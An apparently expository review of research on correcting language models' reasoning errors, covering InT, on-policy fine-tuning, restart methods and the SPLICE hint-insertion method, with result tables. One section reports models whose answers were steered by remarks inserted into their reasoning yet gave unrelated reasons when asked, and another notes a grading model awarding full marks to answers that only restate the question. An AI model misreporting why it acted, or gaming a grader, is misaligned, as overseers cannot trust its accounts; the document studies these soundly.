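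Continuing from the replacement step was about 22 times as likely to succeed as continuing from the mistake. Removing the mistake without replacing it made no difference, so on problems this hard the model needed a replacement step as well as the location of its error.

The reference solution accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the same model's replacements succeeded about a ninth as often. Because Omni-MATH has reference solutions for most of its problems, this comparison measures fairly directly how much a written solution helps a model correct its own work.

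The prototype gave a different result for locating the error alone. Gemini wrote the corrections for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 235 problems, which were easier for that model than the Omni-MATH problems were for the larger one. The success rate was 0.97% when the model started from the problem alone, 2.37% when it continued from the steps before the error, and 3.72% when it was also given Gemini's replacement step. Locating the error seems to help when the model has some chance of continuing correctly on its own.

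The two columns of results in the table don't quite fit the stated 32 continuations per problem. At 32 per problem, there would be 10,688 continuations, and 0.07% of them is about eight, too few to solve 29 problems. About 128 continuations per problem would fit. This doesn't change how the starting points compare, but the chance of solving a problem within 32 continuations may be lower than the last column suggests.

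Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow instructions is critical for the model writing the replacement step, since the reasoning model often started solving the problem instead of correcting the attempt. The evidence for this is mixed, because the reasoning model's replacements led to seven fewer solved problems but a higher overall success rate. The evidence for the larger model's advantage is clearer.

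They also compared the replacements with a hint in the prompt, taken from the first third of the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 18 with replacements, 11 with hints, and 25 with both. However, they had chosen problems that the model failed to solve in 16 attempts with a hint, so the comparison favours the replacements.

Most hard problems remained unsolved even with a replacement step. Only 1,076 of the 4,048 problems in the full collection produced a usable replacement (elsewhere, Yang and colleagues put the total at about 4,500). Fine-tuning therefore used roughly a quarter of the problems, the ones the model could solve with a single replacement step.

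### Which parts of the trace to train on

A corrected attempt has three parts: the steps before the error, the replacement step, and the continuation. InT trains on the first two. If the first error is at step $t^*$ and $\tilde y_{t^*}$ is the replacement, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t<t^*}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log P(\tilde y_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, and each $y_t$ is a whole step whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. (The published formula sums to $t^*$, which would include the wrong step, but the published algorithm stops before it.) In the multiples example, the training text would keep steps 1 to 11, replace step 12 with a new one, perhaps that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, and omit steps 13 to 20.

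This loss makes the wrong step less likely only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The loss also makes the eleven sound steps more likely, whereas outcome-only reward would discourage them along with the mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested these choices on 235 problems from DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems. Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one way.

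| Fine-tuning text | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error and replacement, only if a continuation succeeded | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, without the check for success | 196 | 5.06% |
| Without training on the steps before the error | 162 | 2.87% |
| With training on the continuation as well | 111 | 2.31% |

They don't name the model used in this test. It may have been the prototype, which they also tested on 235 DeepScaleR problems.

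After fine-tuning, the model starts each problem from scratch, so it may take a different route and never reach the situation that the replacement step was written for. Training on the earlier steps as well makes the model more likely to repeat them and reach that situation.

Training on the continuation reduced the number of solved problems by almost half. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying one successful ending narrows the range of endings the model tries during reinforcement learning, which depends on variety. Another possible reason is that a continuation can reach the right answer through lucky guesses or bad reasoning, which training would then reinforce. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

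*CausalOPD* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about chains of cause and effect, takes the opposite approach. It also corrects the first wrong step, but it trains on the corrected step and the continuation and uses the earlier steps only as context. In the puzzle experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, training on a teacher's continuations alone also worked well. The best choice may depend on where the continuation comes from and what training comes next. InT's continuations come from a model that rarely solves these problems, and reinforcement learning follows.

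### Keeping corrections close to the model's own text

Yang and colleagues argue that InT also works well because most of its training text is on-policy. They measured this with the average negative log-likelihood (the fine-tuning loss divided by the number of tokens), which is lower for text the model is more likely to write itself. InT's training text had the lowest value, followed by the same model's complete rewrites of failed attempts (which they call self-reflection), text from DeepSeek-R1, and the reference solutions. After fine-tuning, the models' success on both training and test problems followed nearly the same order, and Yang and colleagues report that the reference solutions consistently gave the worst results.

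InT's average loss is low mostly because its corrections are short. A replacement step is usually under 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000. If the steps before the error have 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.2, and the replacement has 150 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, the average for the whole text is about 0.25. A reference solution with a loss of 1.5 throughout would have an average six times as high, although its tokens are no more surprising to the model than the replacement's. The low average is therefore evidence that InT changes little of the text, but not that the model would write the corrections itself.

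The second part of the argument concerns entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v).$$

If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Suppose the training text contains the unlikely token and fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 0.5 each. The entropy rises to 0.69 nats. When this happens at many points in a long trace, the model's attempts become erratic, and reinforcement learning has fewer good ones to reinforce.

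Longer training could make the model settle on the new tokens, but Yang and colleagues argue that the model would then memorise the solutions and lose reasoning habits that had worked. They found that fine-tuning on highly off-policy text raised entropy, while InT left it near the original level. They acknowledge that the link between likelihood and success may not be causal, and the kinds of text also differ in other ways, such as how much checking they include.

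*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the finding about reference solutions, using the same 4-billion-parameter model and the Omni-MATH problems. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results, both immediately and after reinforcement learning. Showing the model part of the human solution and having it write its own reasoning from the beginning worked better. Fine-tuning on these traces, together with the model's correct unaided attempts, led to higher scores after reinforcement learning on all three test sets.

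Wu, Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only on the attempts the model got right without help. This sped up reinforcement learning at first, but the final scores were lower than with the guided traces and, on one test set, lower than with no fine-tuning. The human solutions therefore added something the model's own successes did not, but only after the model had put the ideas into its own words.

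More general fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its ability on difficult science questions when trained on answers it had rewritten itself than on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1. But rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as its own, so text from a similar model may be close enough. GPT-4.1's rewrites were also better at teaching the intended traits. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to write shorter reasoning. Accuracy held up when the current model continually generated the training text, but fell substantially when the text came from fixed sets of attempts.

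Off-policy solutions can still be useful. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (2026) describes a way to learn selectively from a reference solution when every attempt at a problem fails. The method extracts a plan from the solution and checks which of the solution's tokens become more likely when the model sees that plan. Training then gives these tokens more weight, on the theory that they contain the structure of the argument and not just its author's style. This did better than GRPO across three models and eight benchmarks, with the largest gains for weaker models. The harm may therefore come from copying every word of a solution rather than from training on it.

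### Results after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then trained all the models with GRPO for 400 updates. The InT model had the highest training reward and the smallest share of problems with no correct attempt.

The table shows scores in percent on four olympiad-level or competition benchmarks. The score is pass@8 for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, and the average success rate of single attempts for the other two. "Prompt hints" means reinforcement learning with part of a solution in the prompt.

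| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average of the four | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Prompt hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
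| Self-reflection, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Over the four held-out benchmarks, InT averages 34.9 and standard reinforcement learning averages 32.0, a lead of about 3 points. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 5.5 points (33.72 to 28.26) because their averages also include the reward on the training problems, where InT's lead is largest.

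The researchers emphasise a gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model on IMO-AnswerBench, but standard reinforcement learning alone gained almost 12. The remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem, because the test used only 40 problems, which the researchers selected by hand for answers that a program could easily check. They averaged 128 attempts per problem, which makes the score for those 40 precise, but a different 40 might have given a different ranking. They also considered the other 360 problems in IMO-AnswerBench for training, so this test is closer to the training data than the other tests are. The 5.5-point gain on Apex Shortlist is stronger evidence for InT.

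These IMO-AnswerBench scores aren't comparable with QED-Nano's, because they come from a small selection of problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt. The trained model beat gpt-oss-20b, a larger OpenAI model that scored 23.4% on the same selection with twice the token limit.

Training on reference solutions gave the worst result. The model scored higher on the training problems than after standard reinforcement learning (19.1% against 13.5%), but its held-out average was below that of the untrained model. Its HMMT score fell from 41.6% to 27.5%. It had apparently learned the training problems but lost some of its general ability. Self-reflection used the same reference solutions and the same model as InT, but rewrote each failed attempt completely. It did slightly better than InT on AMO-Bench and worse on the other three benchmarks.

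The comparison with prompt hints is less direct because the model trained with hints used a different set of similarly difficult problems, released with an earlier study of hints. InT also required extra computation before reinforcement learning began, including roughly 130,000 partial attempts (32 continuations for each of about 4,000 problems).

Yang and colleagues didn't compare intervention training with training that uses a process reward model. They explain that no good process reward model existed for Qwen3 models, that existing ones do poorly on difficult problems, and that the Qwen team had used about three million attempts to build its own. These are reasonable grounds for omitting the comparison, but without it the experiment can't show whether replacing a wrong step works better than penalising it.

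To check whether the model had only memorised corrections, Yang and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models on two unseen olympiad problems. In one, both models began with a wrong formula, but only the trained model revised it after finding that it gave an implausible result for $n=3$. In the other, the trained model's reasoning included doubt about whether a pattern held for $n=12$. Two chosen examples can't establish how common this is, but they suggest the model may have learned to check its claims, not just to repeat the corrected steps.

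### InT in exam grading

The closest thing to an independent test of InT comes from a different task, marking exam answers. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this and compared their method with others, including InT. For the private science questions, trained examiners had marked students' answers against an official mark scheme. The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

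| Test questions | Untrained | GRPO | InT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, three subjects, unseen questions | 0.727 | 0.689 | 0.731 |
| Private biology, questions seen in training | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| Private biology, unseen questions | 0.524 | 0.535 | 0.508 |
| Private physics, questions seen in training | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.551 |
| Private physics, unseen questions | 0.456 | 0.465 | 0.409 |

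InT did better than GRPO on the public set, but worse than the untrained model on unseen private questions in both subjects. Those private sets contain only two or three questions each, though hundreds of students answered each question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' method did better than InT in every comparison, but they designed it for grading, and its fine-tuning data included 33,958 correct attempts that InT's did not.

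InT's corrections can make a model worse at recognising answers that deserve no marks. In the public physics set, 11 of the 25 answers deserved none. The untrained model gave zero to about half of those 11, but after InT's fine-tuning stage it no longer gave zero to any of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the corrections redirecting the reasoning towards finding credit, so the model didn't learn when to withhold it. Replacement steps in mathematics also direct the reasoning towards a solution, which is usually appropriate because the problem has one. Such steps may be less suitable for tasks where the right conclusion is that something is missing.

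### Finding the error without a reference solution

Several later methods look for the first error without a reference solution. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a model read its failed attempt and name the first wrong step. The model then restarted just before that step and generated four new continuations. GRPO compared these and trained the model only on the new text, so the shared opening was neither rewarded nor penalized. The only outside information was the correct final answer, and nobody wrote a replacement step.

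They also analysed how much it could help to choose the right place to restart. Suppose that a share $p$ of the situations a model reaches have a next step that is better than its usual choice by at least $\tau$. To guarantee an improvement, the number of samples $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{N_0}{\tau^2p^2} \;\text{ with random restarts,} \qquad n \ge \frac{N_0}{\tau^2} \;\text{ with a perfect guide,}$$

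where $N_0$ depends on the task and the number of steps. If one situation in ten can be improved, the guide reduces the requirement by a factor of 100. The guarantee assumes that the guide is always right about which situations can be improved.

On programming problems, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the restart points the model chose came no later than the first error. The rest came after it and left the error in place. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the model restarted early enough, compared with 16.3% when it restarted too late.

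A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the located restarts had the best result on seven of ten benchmarks, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO. But the gains were mostly outside olympiad mathematics, the subject of the training problems. On olympiad mathematics, the model scored 25.5%, compared with 26.0% before training. This is consistent with InT's test before training, in which its model restarted just before its error on the hardest problems and succeeded only 0.07% of the time. At that rate, a group of four continuations would contain a success about 0.3% of the time, so GRPO would almost never have a success to learn from.

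*Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) finds errors by sampling continuations instead of reading the attempt. It restarts a failed attempt from the middle and checks whether any continuation succeeds. If one does, the fatal error must come later, and if none does, the search moves to the first half. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the error in a 145-step attempt with about eight tests. But this method also works only if the model sometimes succeeds from a sound opening, so it can mistake a difficult step for a fatal one.

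Locating an error too late is worse for InT than for a method that doesn't train on the opening steps, because InT would train the model to repeat the mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that smaller models are especially likely to name a step after the first error. The reference solution should reduce this problem. InT's requirement that a continuation succeed also removes some bad examples, but it can miss those where the continuation recovers from an earlier mistake. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model correctly identified the first wrong step.

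InT also makes only one correction per attempt, so it can't help when the model makes another serious mistake soon afterwards. Later methods correct repeatedly. *MiRL* (2026) trains models to operate a computer through text commands. A teacher model replaces each faulty step before the computer carries it out, and the attempt continues until the next fault. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) also allows successive edits, but it corrects violations of a user's instructions about how to reason, for which no reference solution exists. SPLICE intervenes repeatedly on mathematics problems, adding hints while the model is still working.

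## SPLICE: hints added while the reasoning is being written

A correction inserted into a reasoning trace is useful only if the model uses it when continuing the trace. InT drops a replacement step when all 32 continuations from it fail, but a method that adds several hints to one trace works only if the model follows most of them. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this, because the model normally writes every sentence in its trace. Researchers who have inserted text into traces report seemingly contradictory results.

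### Do models follow inserted text?

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions, such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. Each question has one item that nearly every answer includes, in this case Einstein. Near the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a first-person remark about leaving that item out. A plausible remark gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name. An extreme remark gave an absurd reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Each model answered every question 100 times in each condition, for a total of 45,000 answers.

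| Model | Answers with the usual item, nothing inserted | After an extreme remark | After a plausible remark | Acknowledged the extreme remark | Acknowledged the plausible remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Extreme remarks reduced how often the models included the usual item by 73 to 92 percentage points. Plausible remarks had about the same effect on the Qwen models but a smaller one on R1, a drop of 56 points. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as including a variety of fields, though Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible remarks 71% of the time. In a small case study, the model attributed the omission to the user when the remark was in the user's prompt, but described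 it as its own decision when the remark was in the reasoning.

Other experiments found that models ignore inserted text even when it is correct. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted complete correct solutions into traces for AIME 2024 problems, introduced by the word "Alternatively". The models often went on to write doubts about the solution, and sometimes still gave a wrong answer. One model reached the right answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, writing that it had limited time. The study was small and preliminary, and it gives no overall rejection rate.

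Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured something similar on a larger scale. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models tested, none solved more than 9.2%. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and followed a wrong line of reasoning.

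A model's habit of returning to its own reasoning helps on problems that it can already solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models had already solved. They edited the models' correct traces in seven ways, for example by adding a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models still got the right answer in a majority of eight continuations on nearly every problem. The models typically wrote something like "Wait", identified the insertion as out of place, and returned to their earlier reasoning. On problems that a model can't solve without a hint, the same habit keeps it from using the hint.

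The task probably explains much of the difference from Hao and colleagues' result. Leaving out Einstein takes no skill and contradicts no facts. A mathematical hint can conflict with what the model has already written, and using it may require further steps the model can't carry out. The wording may matter too, since a first-person decision sounds more like the model's own thinking than a textbook solution does. No experiment varied all these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown.

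Models also differ greatly in how often they recover from irrelevant reasoning. When Li and Goyal inserted reasoning about an unrelated problem, Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time on the shared mathematics problems, while the much larger LIMO-32B recovered 29.3%. A hinting method that works with one model may therefore fail with another.

### A demonstrator, a tutor and a student

SPLICE, which Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) present in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, uses inserted hints to produce training data. It involves three models:

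- The **demonstrator**, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, is a reasoning model that attempts the problems.
- The **tutor** compares the demonstrator's work with a reference solution and writes hints. It is a set of Gemini 2.5 models, with the most capable, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging whether a solution is correct and a cheaper one writing the hints.
- The **student**, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, learns from the finished traces by supervised fine-tuning. It is the same model that InT trained.

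The human experts in SPLICE are people who posted solutions to competition problems on Art of Problem Solving. Nobody reads the demonstrator's traces or writes hints by hand, whereas CoRT's annotators did both. The tutor never has to solve a problem by itself, and the student is tested without the tutor or its hints.

Unlike InT, SPLICE corrects a stronger model's attempt as many times as needed, and the student trains on the whole trace, including the hints and everything the stronger model wrote after them.

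### The loop

Before the first attempt, the tutor breaks the reference solution into an ordered list of small steps. The loop then runs as follows, for at most 15 rounds:

1. The demonstrator reasons about the problem and writes a solution.
2. The tutor judges the written solution five times, without seeing the reasoning behind it. If all five verdicts are favourable, the trace enters the dataset.
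3. Otherwise, the tutor marks each step on its list as correct, incorrect or missing in the written solution.
4. If more steps are correct than in any earlier round, the next hint will be one level weaker. If not, it will be one level stronger.
5. The tutor finds the last constructive paragraph of the reasoning and deletes everything after it.
6. The tutor writes a hint towards the first step that isn't yet correct, and the demonstrator continues from there.

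SPLICE edits traces in the middle, but in the published algorithm the tutor waits for a written solution before looking for where to cut. It doesn't interrupt the demonstrator at its first mistake. As in InT, it is clear by then whether the model corrected a mistake by itself.

A paragraph counts as constructive if it does something useful, such as deriving a correct step, setting a sensible subgoal, finding an error or taking up an earlier hint. Restating old results or jumping to a conclusion doesn't count. Because the tutor keeps everything up to the last constructive paragraph, an earlier mistake can survive. If the demonstrator makes a false claim and notices it three paragraphs later, the tutor's instructions allow both the claim and the correction to stay. Mahdavi and colleagues write that their traces never contain a known error followed by its correction, but this rule doesn't guarantee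 that.

The hints have five levels. The examples below are invented and use the earlier problem about multiples of 4 and 6, where the demonstrator has mistaken the overlap for the multiples of 24.

| Level | What the hint may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal, with no method | "Next I should count the numbers that are in both groups." |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | "I need to find the number whose multiples are exactly the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6." |
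| 2 | A method for establishing it | "I can go through the multiples of 6 and see which is the first that 4 divides." |
| 3 | An outline of the whole argument needed next | "I should find the least common multiple, show that every number in both groups is a multiple of it, count those up to 1,000, and subtract them once." |
| 4 | The complete step, and nothing after it | "The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, so the overlap is the multiples of 12. There are 83 of them up to 1,000." |

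A 30-billion-parameter model wouldn't need help with this problem, but the process is the same on hard ones. In a complete run, the tutor's list could have four steps: there are 250 multiples of 4, there are 166 multiples of 6, the overlap is the 83 multiples of 12, and the answer is $250+166-83=333$.

| Round | The demonstrator's written solution | Correct steps | Best earlier count | What the tutor does |
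|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtracts the multiples of 24 and gets 375 | 2 | 0 | Cuts back to the last sound paragraph and adds a level 0 hint |
| 2 | Ignores the hint and gets 375 again | 2 | 2 | Removes the ignored hint and adds one at level 1 |
| 3 | Gets 375 again | 2 | 2 | Removes that hint and adds one at level 2 |
| 4 | Finds the multiples of 12, but miscalculates the total as 343 | 3 | 2 | Keeps the work on the multiples of 12 and adds a level 1 hint about the total |
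| 5 | Gets 333 | 4 | 3 | Accepts the solution |

The finished trace contains the opening paragraphs, the level 2 hint, the discovery about multiples of 12, the level 1 hint and the correct total. It omits the number 24 and the two ignored hints. In the trace used to train the student, the two remaining hints read as useful questions raised within the reasoning itself.

The hint level depends on the demonstrator's progress on this attempt, not on an estimate of the problem's difficulty. Comparing the number of correct steps in each round with the best earlier count also stops the level from falling too soon. If a solution drops from three correct steps to two and then returns to three, it has only matched its earlier best, so the next hint still gets stronger.

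### Getting the demonstrator to use a hint

In early runs, the demonstrator often responded to a hint by ending its reasoning immediately, or by writing "Wait" or "But" and returning to its old approach. Earlier research had found both problems. In one example from *ConciseHint* (2025), a method that inserts reminders to be brief while a model reasons, reminders every 64 tokens made a model stop without a final answer. When the reminders came at the very end of the text so far, another model once stopped thinking too early and once repeated itself.

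In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions of a problem while a model was working on it. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late, and the researchers attribute about 80% of the errors to self-doubt, their term for a model's failure to check and accept the new information. When they asked models to hurry, more than 90% of the new errors occurred when models abandoned their reasoning immediately.

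SPLICE uses three measures against this. The first is to rewrite each hint in the demonstrator's style. One tutor model decides the mathematical content, and a second call rewrites it using the demonstrator's typical phrases, with instructions to add no new mathematics.

The second is a fixed opening for every hint: a statement that the reasoning isn't finished, a suggestion of something to verify, and then two to five questions about the errors in the last solution. At level 4, an instruction to check the supplied step replaces the questions. In the multiples example, one question might be whether every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24. Such a question shows where the mistake is, so even a level 0 hint reveals more than its definition suggests.

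The third measure applies for 200 tokens after a hint. During that time, the software prevents the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or writing any of eleven words that often introduce a change of direction, including "wait", "but", "however" and "actually". The demonstrator can still reject the hint, but only after writing something about it.

The evidence for these choices is mixed. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the first part of a trace, the model continued in the new, more assertive style, so the style of inserted text influences what follows. However, the paraphrased traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including inserting false statements. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an insertion made models more likely to recover. The gain was 20.5 percentage points when the insertion was the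 start of unrelated reasoning early in the trace, and about one point when it was a wrong step.

A model that doubts a correct insertion may still accept it. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a model wrote "Wait", checked a correct step that another model had supplied, and then used it. Banning such words therefore relies on the hint being right. It usually should be, because the tutor can see a reference solution, but if the tutor makes a mistake, the ban suppresses the reaction that would best help the demonstrator notice it. Mahdavi and colleagues say their measures made the demonstrator take up hints more often, but they don't report by how much or which measure helped most.

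### From 768 usable traces to 2,130

The loop ran on 2,500 problems, some from AIME and the rest proof problems from the IMO and similar competitions. The demonstrator solved 768 without a hint. Of the 1,732 it first failed, it completed 1,362 (79%) with at least one hint, for a total of 2,130 accepted traces. On the remaining 370, it ignored or contradicted every hint, even at level 4.

These successes depend on the tutor's judgment, and requiring five favourable verdicts didn't exclude every bad solution. Mahdavi and colleagues later found ten accepted traces whose written solutions answered a different problem from the one asked.

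They also found three more common defects. In 98 traces, the tutor had damaged the text while shortening reasoning that exceeded 50,000 tokens. In 18, part of the reasoning had ended up in the written solution. In 238, the hints had reached level 4 without measurable progress. The researchers trained students with and without these traces to measure their effect.

### Results on AIME and on proofs

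Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned the same student on five datasets, including two for comparison. One contained the demonstrator's unaided attempts at all 2,500 problems, whether or not they succeeded. The other contained only the 768 successful attempts. This resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that the attempts came from a stronger model.

The students then made eight attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, and 32 attempts at each of 45 recent proof problems from the IMO and from Canadian and Iranian competitions. Each proof received a grade from 0 to 7.

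| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof grade | Proofs graded 6 or higher (of 1,440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE without damaged or over-hinted traces | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

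Compared with training on all unaided attempts, SPLICE without the damaged traces raised AIME accuracy by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the mean proof grade by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27). The grade rose on 33 of the 45 proof problems and fell on 12. The improvements are real but small. The student still wrote very few good proofs, and two thirds of its attempts earned less than one mark out of seven.

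Training on unaided successes is the more demanding comparison, since it also removes the demonstrator's failures but needs no hints. Training on SPLICE traces without the damaged ones scored 4.6 points higher on AIME. Its lead in mean proof grade was 0.11 (interval −0.01 to 0.23), which could be due to the choice of problems. Training on all the SPLICE traces gave a clearer lead on proofs, 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27), but its 1.7-point lead on AIME was uncertain. No version of SPLICE was clearly better than unaided successes on both measures.

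This comparison also favours SPLICE because SPLICE allowed up to 15 rounds, while the set of unaided successes comes from a single attempt at each problem. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that this set can't be made larger because it includes every problem that the demonstrator solves alone. However, the demonstrator would probably have solved many more problems without a hint if it had made 15 independent attempts at each. An experiment that gave both methods the same amount of computation would show more clearly what the hints add.

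The intervals also account only for variation from the choice of test problems. Mahdavi and colleagues trained one student per dataset, so part of each difference may come from random variation in training.

Language models graded the proofs, using marking schemes based on reference solutions. The final grade averaged three judges' grades and had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs. One judge, an Nvidia model, gave full marks to some submissions that only repeated the question. It did so in all five of its readings, so averaging them didn't help, and the researchers added a rule to override its grade when it was far higher than the others. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also decided which solutions entered the SPLICE dataset. The SPLICE students may therefore have learned to write what that judge accepts, although the other two judges limit the effect.

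### Proofs that the student doesn't finish

The proof results depend heavily on how the researchers treated unfinished attempts. Many students started repeating themselves and never wrote a solution. In these cases, the researchers cut the text where the repetition began, added a fixed ending to the reasoning, and gave the student up to 5,000 more tokens to write its proof.

| Training data | Attempts finished without help (of 1,440) | Mean grade of those | Of those, graded 6 or higher | Mean grade if unfinished attempts scored 0 |
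|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 1,268 | 0.99 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Unaided successes only | 827 | 1.18 | 24 | 0.68 |
| All SPLICE traces | 843 | 1.27 | 16 | 0.74 |
| SPLICE without damaged traces | 820 | 1.12 | 17 | 0.64 |
| SPLICE without damaged or over-hinted traces | 927 | 1.16 | 28 | 0.75 |

The last column is calculated from the reported counts and averages, with unfinished attempts graded as zero. On that basis, the student trained on all unaided attempts would have the highest mean grade, which reverses the main result. Of the 41 proofs by the main SPLICE student that earned 6 or more, 24 came from attempts that the researchers had to end.

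Mahdavi and colleagues defend their procedure by arguing that the alternative would favour whichever student stops most reliably. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a student can reason, and software could cut repetitions in practice too. But without such software, the student that was never given a hint would produce better proofs on average. Hints can't be the only reason students have trouble finishing, because the one trained on unaided successes had almost as much trouble.

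### Damaged traces and too many hints

Removing the 121 damaged traces lowered the mean proof grade slightly, from 1.21 to 1.15, but raised the number of proofs graded 6 or higher from 25 to 41. Among attempts that earned at least 4, the share that reached 6 rose from 19% to 33%. AIME accuracy rose by about three points. Most of the damage occurred when the tutor had to shorten a trace to about 80% of its length and remove remarks that seemed unnecessary. This may have done harm by removing expressions of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases also removed them and led to less accurate reasoning.

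Removing another 219 traces, in which strong hints had brought no progress, made little difference to the grades. The main effect was that the student finished more attempts without help, 927 instead of 820, and repetition became less common among the rest. A plausible explanation is that the student had learned from these traces, where a model receives one hint after another, to keep going without making progress.

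Mahdavi and colleagues predicted both effects from the records of how each trace was made, before looking at test results, which makes the explanation more convincing than if they had found the pattern afterwards. But each step compares one trained student with another, and the 41 top proofs cover only six problems, while the 25 cover five.

Another possible drawback of hints is that they push the student towards the official solution. After training on the full SPLICE dataset, the student tried an average of 3.09 different approaches per proof problem, compared with 3.40 after training on unaided attempts. This difference is within the margin of error, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the damaged traces.

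### A stronger tutor and no reinforcement learning

The tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is stronger than both the demonstrator and the student, and Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested a weaker one. The tutor's advantage comes partly from the human reference solution and partly from its own ability, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. It would be useful to know how much each contributes, because a method that needs a stronger tutor can't easily improve the strongest models.

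The researchers also didn't compare SPLICE with outcome-only reward. This is understandable for proofs, but AIME answers are easy to check, and outcome-only reward clearly improved the same student in InT's experiments. It is an open question whether SPLICE would do better than outcome-only reward or make a better starting point for it.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of student either. Mahdavi and colleagues used an ordinary instruction-following model as the student. They cite research in which training on text from a teacher that had seen the solution helped such models but made reasoning models up to 17% less accurate.

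### Hints that the student writes for itself

The hints make up about 4% of the tokens in the SPLICE traces, but they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the loss at the start of fine-tuning, because the untrained student assigned them low probability even after the tutor had rewritten them in the demonstrator's style. After training on SPLICE without damaged traces, the student wrote passages that resemble the tutor's hints in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts, while students trained without hints never wrote such passages.

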